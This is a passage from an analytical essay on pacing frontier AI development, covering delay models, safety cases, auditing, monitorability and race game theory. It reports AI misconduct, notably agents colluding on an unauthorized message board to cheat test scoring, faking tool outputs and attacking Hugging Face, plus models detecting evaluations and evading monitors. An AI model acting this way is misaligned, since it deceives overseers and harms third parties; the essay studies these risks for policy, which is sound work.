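These calculations assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but a country that slows down alone has only until its rivals catch up. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts US labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers currently learn so much from American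 models and algorithms.

A year is shorter than most of the delays in the tables, but it can still matter a lot. In the simple example, it lowers the risk from 20% to 10% if the risk halves every year, and to about 17% if it halves every five years. Research is unlikely to become fast enough to make the best delay as short as a year, because the risk would have to halve about every seven weeks. As long as the risk takes more than about eight months to halve, faster research makes every part of a year's delay more valuable.

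Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a piece published by Forethought, argues that the US has more room than its lead in months suggests. By pacing, Parrack means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The real American advantage, in this view, is about nine times as much computing power as China. (Freedom Frequency puts it at roughly seven times, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten.)

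Parrack estimates that a single leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. With equally capable AI, that might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. The US could use part of its lead for safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power. Even if both countries had equally good AI, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half of its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China.

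Parrack also questions whether racing is faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lead also matters little if China can steal the models, so time spent on security may protect more of the lead than it uses up.

This is a good argument that the US has room to go slower than its maximum speed, but not much slower than China. In one of its examples, the AI Futures Project supposes that full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At Chinese speed, using Parrack's factor of 1.9, it would take about 34 months. The extra 16 months are close to the AI Futures Project's own estimate that pacing within the US can gain at most about a year.

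Whether that is enough depends on how safe people want to be. In the same example, the AI Futures Project supposes that the US could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while staying ahead of China. That would be a huge improvement but still leave an appalling risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, agrees that slowing down helps, but objects that Amodei seems to expect very low risk without much international coordination. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, even with AI systems accelerating the research, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause now and try very hard to negotiate one. If that failed, he would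 want the US to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The simple example supports Lifland on this point. Reducing the risk from 20% to 1% takes more than four years if the risk halves every year, and more than eight if it halves every two years. Measures within one country would gain far less time. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their proposed cap on computing power for capabilities R&D would gain a year, which they consider most likely insufficient. The US can follow Parrack's advice without waiting for anyone, but if Lifland is right about how hard alignment is, it should use the time to reach an agreement as well as to do research.

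Improvements in algorithms would limit how long an agreement could last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that stood still in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, when researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but AI systems could also speed up the work. Inspectors can find large data centers much more easily than a few people improving algorithms in secret. This is a large part of why Carlsmith doubts that an agreement could last for decades, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

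### What the models leave out

Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations greatly affects the best length of delay. If each year of waiting loses only 0.1 percentage points, Carlsmith's figure, the best delay in the simple example is seven years when the risk halves every year, 24 years when it halves every five, and 56 years when it halves every 20. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future should therefore usually accept a much longer delay than someone who wants to live to see it.

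Even so, humanity should not wait forever. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer. In the example with a halving time of two years, someone who counts only deaths today would launch at a risk of about 2.2%, while someone who counts only the survival of civilization would wait until the risk fell to 0.3%.

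People also want things other than a long life. Carlsmith notes that if Bostrom's model described our interests correctly, we should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone lives like that, and it isn't clear that everyone else is making a mistake. Bostrom grants that the best delay would be significantly longer if life beyond about 70 added little. He rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor would instead shorten the best delay, because they have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

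Bostrom's result is better treated as one consideration, that delaying AI harms people alive today, than as an answer to how long to wait. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent. That reading has some basis, since Bostrom does favor moving quickly toward advanced AI in some scenarios. But many of the optimal delays in his models last for years, and he says explicitly that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

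The world may also become more dangerous during the delay. Existing AI systems could, for example, help more people make biological weapons before defenses catch up. In the simple example, if the risk halves every two years, doubling the yearly loss from waiting shortens the best delay by one halving time, from 6.4 years to 4.4. Carlsmith considers rising background risk his biggest doubt about long delays, and says it might be a reason to pause earlier, before AI systems make such weapons easier to build. He still expects the first gains from alignment research to outweigh this added danger. He also points out that the years after superintelligence might be dangerous too, in which case hurrying would gain less safety than the models assume. Conditions could also improve during the delay. Bostrom says that an effective treatment for aging might make it worth waiting as long as 50 years.

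A delay can also add risk. If companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms while developers hold back, capabilities may jump when the delay ends. This is called an overhang. At the rate Carlsmith cites, two years of algorithmic progress would make the same chips eight times as effective, and four years would make them 64 times as effective. After such a jump, alignment researchers would have much less time at each new level of capability, and everyone else would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. If the jump added as much risk as the research had removed, the delay would not have reduced risk overall.

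The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it more for international agreements than for the shorter delays possible within one country. Parrack's strategy also creates some, because the US could use the computing power it keeps out of research to speed up again.

Developers don't have to use everything they have held back at once, though. Under a standing rule that applies at each level of capability, they would go through the intermediate levels one at a time. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement could tighten its limits on computing power as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that countries couldn't use their spare chips to race if an agreement collapsed. These remedies work best when they cover every serious competitor. A country that slows down alone may have to use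 everything it has held back as soon as a rival gets close.

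## Can alignment and evaluation results show what to slow down and when to resume?

A standing rule causes much less delay if it stops only the dangerous steps. Suppose developers will train ten more generations of models, one of the ten would be dangerous, and researchers need six months to make that one safe. Delaying every generation by six months would add five years in total, compared with six months for delaying only the dangerous one. If each year of waiting means a loss of 0.75 percentage points, as in the simple example above, the total loss is about 0.4 points instead of 3.8.

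Saving that much requires knowing which generation is dangerous and how to fix it. Alignment research helps with both, since researchers who understand how a model learns to deceive people can test for deception and train it away. This is the targeting argument for treating restraint and alignment progress as complements. Better research reduces how much development has to be slowed, and restraint gives companies a commercial reason to do the research, because the research is how they get permission to continue. The saving disappears if the dangerous generation passes the tests.

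### From company promises to outside permission

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023 as a commitment companies would make about their own models, and a company first piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have since published one. In these policies, which include the responsible scaling policies mentioned earlier, a company commits to add certain protections before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, observed that people with very different expectations about AI progress can support such commitments, because they take effect only when a model reaches a threshold. It also warned that the commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track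 to fill that role.

Safety cases gave companies a way to show that they had kept these promises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a complement to company policies. A policy covers a whole organization, while a safety case covers one system, so a developer can use a safety case to explain how it applied the vaguer parts of its policy to that system. The plans compared in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* include a rule that allows general deployment only after a governance body approves a safety case, and another that pauses development if a model poses a critical risk.

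*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the usual version of safety-case-based pacing, which became popular in 2026. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

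### One round of the process

After training a new model, a company might start by testing what it can do. If the model is too poor a hacker to escape from the company's servers, the safety case can rely on that without establishing anything about the model's motives. Companies have relied heavily on such arguments. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains, they justify releasing a model partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk it poses.

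If a model could escape, the company has to show instead that the model doesn't try to, or that monitoring would catch it if it did. Suppose the company reports that its monitors stopped every simulated escape. The auditors, who may work inside the company with much the same access as its employees, notice that the people who built the monitors also invented all the escapes, so they reject the case and development stops. The company's researchers now have a well-defined problem: finding attacks that the monitors miss and then improving the monitors. If the auditors accept the revised case, the company can deploy the model, and the process starts over with the next model.

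The AI Futures Project has sketched a version that uses numbers instead of a yes or no. Several independent assessors would each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with a maximum. Its example maximum is an existential risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. If their risks were independent and each company used its full allowance, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project admits that its figure is enormous, but says that getting the risk even that low might be extremely difficult.

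### The case against waiting for safety cases

Westover thinks this is the wrong way to slow down at present. He argues that even with a perfect test of whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, blocking only the deployments that fail it would be a mistake. A company close to building a dangerous model already knows most of how to build it, and anyone who steals that knowledge won't make a safety case before using it. Companies' security is too weak to rule out such a theft. The rule would also discourage companies from releasing models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, so everyone else would know less about what AI can do.

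His analogy is a driver heading for a cliff who plans to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes might work more slowly than expected. AI companies would be trying to stop while capabilities are improving quickly. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company keeps developing during three months of testing, auditing and argument, its newest model may handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the time the auditors decide.

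Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgments about confusing evidence, under great pressure to let progress continue. They might find no strong evidence of danger even when the danger was high, and companies would then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Regulators could also favor some companies over others, because bias would be hard to prove.

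An audit can be worse than no audit if it makes companies less careful. Suppose companies would avoid a third of dangerous steps through their own caution, but stop being cautious once they rely on auditors. The audits then make things worse if they miss more than two-thirds of the dangerous steps. Alignment research in general can also make things worse when people take a modest result as a reason to build the next model sooner.

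Others share these doubts about safety cases. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such cases if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, and its author doesn't expect any company that can't make one to hold back voluntarily. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds basic problems in how alignment researchers have understood safety cases, then shows how they could borrow methods from established safety engineering, using the example of a model that deceives its developers about its aims. Better methods would help, but engineers in older industries can also learn from a long record of accidents, and AI companies can't safely learn about AI takeovers by letting them happen.

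### The case for judging risk directly

Westover and the AI Futures Project, where Westover's essay appeared, disagree mostly about what to do first. In an earlier proposal, in August, the project called limits based on risk its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that such a system would need more preparation and be hard to run competently. Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment while other limits are in force.

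Limits based on risk have some advantages over caps on computing power. Suppose a company discovers that its model has been trying to align the next model to itself instead of to people. A cap on computing power would allow the company to keep using that model, only more slowly. A limit on risk would give the company a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had a fix. A risk limit would also reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning in a form that people can read.

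Auditors may also time a slowdown better. The AI Futures Project expects that holding research to a constant share of computing power would add time mostly while AI systems are still relatively weak. In principle, auditors could instead let companies move quickly through the safe stages and make them wait in the sweet spot, where extra time is more useful.

Amodei's proposals combine the two approaches. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for legislation, which include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This commitment is also conditional, but it is very loose because it depends on what the company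 believes.

A rule that lets companies earn permission to proceed should also meet less resistance than a halt with no stated end. Carlsmith wants companies to be able to meet the standards, and a company that can meet them has less reason to fight them. This is a good political argument, but only if some companies can qualify. If no company can make a sound case, auditors must either refuse everyone, which amounts to a pause, or approve bad cases.

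Conditions can also make a rule harder to follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that persuading companies to agree to conditional pauses isn't strictly easier than persuading them to pause outright, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. He is discussing evidence about what rivals will do, but evidence about a model's motives is at least as ambiguous. A rule such as "stop using models trained after January" leaves much less room for argument than one such as "stop if the model might be scheming".

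Some people also doubt that the saving matters much. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks restraining AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with restraining it too little. She also considers it very unlikely that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Her view fits the earlier calculations better if one cares mainly about humanity's long-term future than if one counts deaths during the delay. Five years at 0.75 points a year is small next to a large chance of losing everything, but it is not minuscule.

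### Models that suspect a test

Auditors need to know how a model behaves when it isn't being watched, but models are getting better at noticing when they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but auditors can't assume this, so good behavior in the test doesn't establish how the model behaves when unwatched.

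Auditors could lose most of their evidence if a model often suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 500 independent tests, auditors can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.6% of the time in similar situations. If they count only the 4% of tests in which it didn't suspect a test, they have 20 left, and can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the situations a model fails to recognize as tests may not be the ones in which it would be tempted to misbehave.

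AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when the company is testing them. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test, so better simulations should help. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents look for misbehavior. A model is less likely to take real use for a test, but evidence from real use arrives only after the company has started relying on the model.

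Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This undermines the safety cases that would matter most. As models show dangerous abilities in tests, companies can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster. They must rely instead on monitoring and on evidence about the model's behavior, just as both become less reliable.

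Evaluations can show what to slow down long before they can show when to resume, because even weak tests are useful for deciding what to stop. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and auditors catch half of the dangerous models while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous rises from 10% to 53% if they flag it, but falls only to 5.5% if they pass it.

### Measuring capability without judging safety

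Even blunt limits require measurements, and the most familiar one, training compute, has become less reliable. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations, commonly 10²⁶. In December, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains.

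Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss highly capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold had left regulation unable to reach an incident involving Hugging Face, an AI company that was among the targets of OpenAI's escaped agents in July. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A lower threshold will help for a while, but algorithms will keep improving.

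A threshold on training compute fails to identify dangerous models if small training runs can produce them. This is a weaker objection to capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities R&D, because a cap only has to slow research down, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for that research.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure, log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next fragment of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the fragment that actually comes next, so a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki argues that developers should compare this number and use it in shared safety standards. He suggests common limits that developers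 wouldn't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone.

This variation on the targeting argument doesn't require anyone to prove that the next model is dangerous. How long the restraint lasts would depend only on progress on oversight. Taylor and colleagues found that oversight is getting harder, so developers would have to reverse that trend before they could continue, which seems like the right incentive.

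The measure can detect changes in speed. Using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. However, the models were tested on only a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions one researcher's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artifact.

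Pretraining loss is a poor guide to what a model can do after the rest of its training. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

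Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, and would like it to cover improvements in algorithms too. Auditing perplexity seems much easier than auditing a safety case, which requires judging a model's goals.

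### How good evaluation has to be

A simple model, again with invented numbers, gives a sense of when targeted limits beat blunt ones. Let *q* be the share of development steps that are dangerous, *L* the loss from taking a dangerous step, and *c* the cost of holding up a safe one. Auditors approve a share *m* of the dangerous steps by mistake and block a share *f* of the safe ones. A blunt limit that stops everything costs (1 − *q*)*c* per step on average. Relying on the auditors costs *qmL* + (1 − *q*)*fc*. Their judgment is better than the blunt limit if

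*m* < (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*c* / (*qL*)

With *f* at 5%, auditors can afford to miss at most these shares of the dangerous steps:

| Share of steps that are dangerous | *L* is 10 times *c* | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | any | 94% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 86% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 22% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Targeting works well when danger is rare or the stakes are modest, which may be why conditional commitments seemed reasonable in 2023, but the stakes are no longer modest. At 0.75 percentage points a year, a six-month delay does about 0.4 points of harm. A step certain to end in catastrophe is about 270 times as bad as that delay, and one with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is about 27 times as bad. If a tenth of all steps are dangerous, then for targeting to work, auditors can miss at most about 3% of them when catastrophe is certain and 32% when its chance is one in ten. Someone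 who cares only about humanity's survival, and so considers delay less harmful, should demand auditors who miss far fewer.

It would also be hard to know whether auditors were good enough. Showing with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 3% of dangerous models would require a trial with about 100 such models in which they caught every one. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose and see whether auditors notice, but a model that learned to hide its aims on its own may be harder to catch. Nobody has shown that auditors can meet this standard for models that recognize most of their tests. Until someone does, passing an audit shouldn't be enough to lift a blunt limit, but a model that fails one should be stopped even if the limit allows it.

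Westover's preferred stopgaps include a waiting period before new models can work on AI R&D and a cap on the computing power that companies use for it. Neither requires judging a model's motives, though someone still has to decide which activities count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let dangerous work escape the limit. Under a blunt limit, restricting harmless work mostly wastes time and money. But a clumsy limit could stay in place once adopted, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one. This is a reason to start trial audits now, before decisions have to depend entirely on their results.

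The table assumes that blunt limits last until the danger has gone, which makes them look better than they are. A six-month limit that simply expires only delays the dangerous model by six months, unless researchers use the time to make it safe or to learn to recognize it. Pachocki's milestone would tie the end of the limit to that work. But his proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether developers had reached the milestone, and the developers themselves would be a bad choice.

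## Does safety research make a slowdown easier to agree on and to trust?

A company has little reason to join a slowdown unless it thinks the danger is real and expects its rivals to keep their word. Safety researchers can supply evidence on both points, but if their work also makes racing less dangerous, it can give the company a reason to race.

### How one incident persuaded people

An investigation by outsiders made the July escape of OpenAI's agents much stronger evidence for slowing down. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on their cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most often, they joined to learn how the test's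 scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the group. Others faked the output of their tools, although the fakes the investigators saw were crude trials that anyone could notice.

Before the investigation, people had thought that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators could also explain the attack, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Without that reasoning, it would have been hard to tell agents that wanted a better score from agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face. Research that keeps models' reasoning readable therefore helps people learn from accidents. It can also make an incident look less sinister. In this case,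 the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

The investigation was small. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of the full report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They looked mostly at one week in July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

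In his September essay, Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He fears what a more capable swarm could do if it were no better aligned. He wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because others, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents.

The cause may have been narrow. At least one agent had concluded that it couldn't complete its task honestly, and the main model involved was unusually persistent, so better tests and training might fix the problem without a slowdown. But companies increasingly give agents hard goals and leave them alone for long periods, and nobody knows how reliably training can stop an agent from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. A slowdown would give researchers time to find out, which would be useful even if the cause was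 narrow.

Successful research can also weaken this kind of persuasion. If researchers learn to prevent small incidents before they can prevent large ones, the public will get fewer warnings while the worst danger remains. Researchers can partly make up for this by publishing experiments in which models misbehave, but these are less vivid than a real attack on another company.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, mention that the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon voiced support for pacing. Yet in November, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still be unwilling to go first.

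### Outsiders inside the company

A promise to slow down is weak if nobody can check whether it is kept. A company that secretly keeps going gains a lead, so even a company that would prefer to honor an agreement has to worry that it will be the only one doing so.

Companies' own reports don't solve the problem. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place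 inside banks.

Embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown in ways that people testing a released model can't. A released model reveals little about a stronger one the company may already be using internally. Evaluators who can see the company's training runs and talk to its staff could notice if it started a run it had promised to postpone. They could also confirm figures companies publish about themselves. In December, for instance, Kaplan released the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to OpenAI's release of its own. Companies rarely share such data, and a rival would have more reason to believe it if an outsider had checked it.

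Anthropic started giving METR this kind of access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

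That last right soon proved useful. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It had also found much of the removed evidence ambiguous. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had hardly any important removals beyond those noted in the report.

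The removals are a serious problem for anyone judging METR's reasoning, but a less serious one for a pacing agreement. A rival needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and METR can in principle publish that without revealing Anthropic's methods.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the people it evaluates, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with similar ties might have to recuse themselves.

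The objection about authority is the most important. An evaluator who can only raise an alarm may be enough if rivals will respond to it themselves, but a rule also needs someone who can enforce it. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would stop companies from sending evaluators away whenever they liked, though it wouldn't by itself make the evaluators more independent. It also wouldn't put evaluators inside Chinese companies, and Amodei acknowledges that an international agreement would be difficult to verify.

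### When waiting is the best reply to waiting

Even perfect verification would achieve little if both sides still wanted to race. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks the comparison may be too pessimistic, and gives an example with two countries.

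Suppose a country thinks that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise it shapes the world order. If its rival builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world order. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones each country would have shaped.

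Carlsmith doesn't say how much the country values each outcome, so assume that extinction is worth 0, a world order shaped by the country itself is worth 1, one shaped by its rival 0.5, and the compromise 0.75. If both rush, assume that each has an even chance of finishing first. The country's expected values are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
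| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does better by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in return for a somewhat better world order. If the rival sees things the same way, this is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both countries could settle into waiting or into rushing, since neither would gain by switching alone.

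The country's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to wait. With these numbers, it should wait if it puts that chance above about 46%. Inspectors can help without providing certainty, because they only have to raise each country's confidence above that threshold. Alignment research can also lower the threshold. If it cuts the risk from 10% to 1% when both countries wait, a 38% chance that the rival will wait is enough. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that treats its rival's betrayal as inevitable gives the rival a good reason to rush.

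Other assumptions can produce a different game. If each country values a world order shaped by its rival at less than about 0.11, and the compromise is still halfway between, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If instead both projects go ahead when both countries rush, and each can fail independently of the other, the risk of extinction is 80%. If the survivors got the compromise, rushing against a rushing rival would be worth only 0.15, compared with 0.20 for waiting, so both countries would wait without any agreement.

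Carlsmith's biggest caveat is that governments may have false beliefs or may not act rationally. A government that thinks the risk from misaligned AI is negligible will rush no matter what its rival does, and won't want an agreement. Convincing research on the danger might change its mind, which inspections can't do.

### A race against a rising threshold

Fudenberg and Koh studied when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. This risk can grow as the firm gets further above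 the threshold. A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0

so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them.

When both firms are at the threshold, they can race at speed 1 or pace themselves at speed *g*, which carries no risk. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster under which an endless race would be worth as much to them as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, always racing isn't an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, permanent pacing and always racing are both equilibria.

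The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. It is relatively small because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm whose rival races anyway suffers that harm whether or not it slows down, so it gives up more profit growth by slowing down. That amount, (1 − *g*)α, is the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, each firm is willing to slow down with its rival but not alone, as in the stag hunt. Even a small loss can be enough to make a firm race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader races from the start because it would earn about 1.5% less if it slowed down until its rival caught up and then had to race anyway.

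Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that follows a quickly rising threshold gives up less growth. But it doesn't necessarily eliminate the racing equilibrium, because it can also make racing less dangerous. If the danger is proportional to how far the leader is above the threshold, it grows more slowly when safety research nearly keeps up with the race.

Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above the threshold. With the profit and discount rates from Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3), the cutoffs work out as follows:

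| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium if κ is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 7.45 |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 4.75 |
| Approaching 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If κ is 2.5, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes pacing possible where only racing was before. If κ is 6, the same improvement rules out permanent racing. But if κ is 3, pacing and racing both remain equilibria however close *g* gets to 1. So even when safety research makes an agreement worth keeping, the firms could keep racing simply because each expects the other to.

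A low threshold can also undermine pacing. While the firms wait for safety research to catch up, they forgo growth and remain exposed to any danger they have already created. If research has fallen far enough behind, they prefer to keep racing. Progress on alignment before a slowdown can therefore make the slowdown easier to sustain.

The model's main weakness here is that *g* is fixed, whereas companies choose how much safety research to do, and more capable AI may speed that research up. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm they cause everyone else.

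### What hidden progress changes

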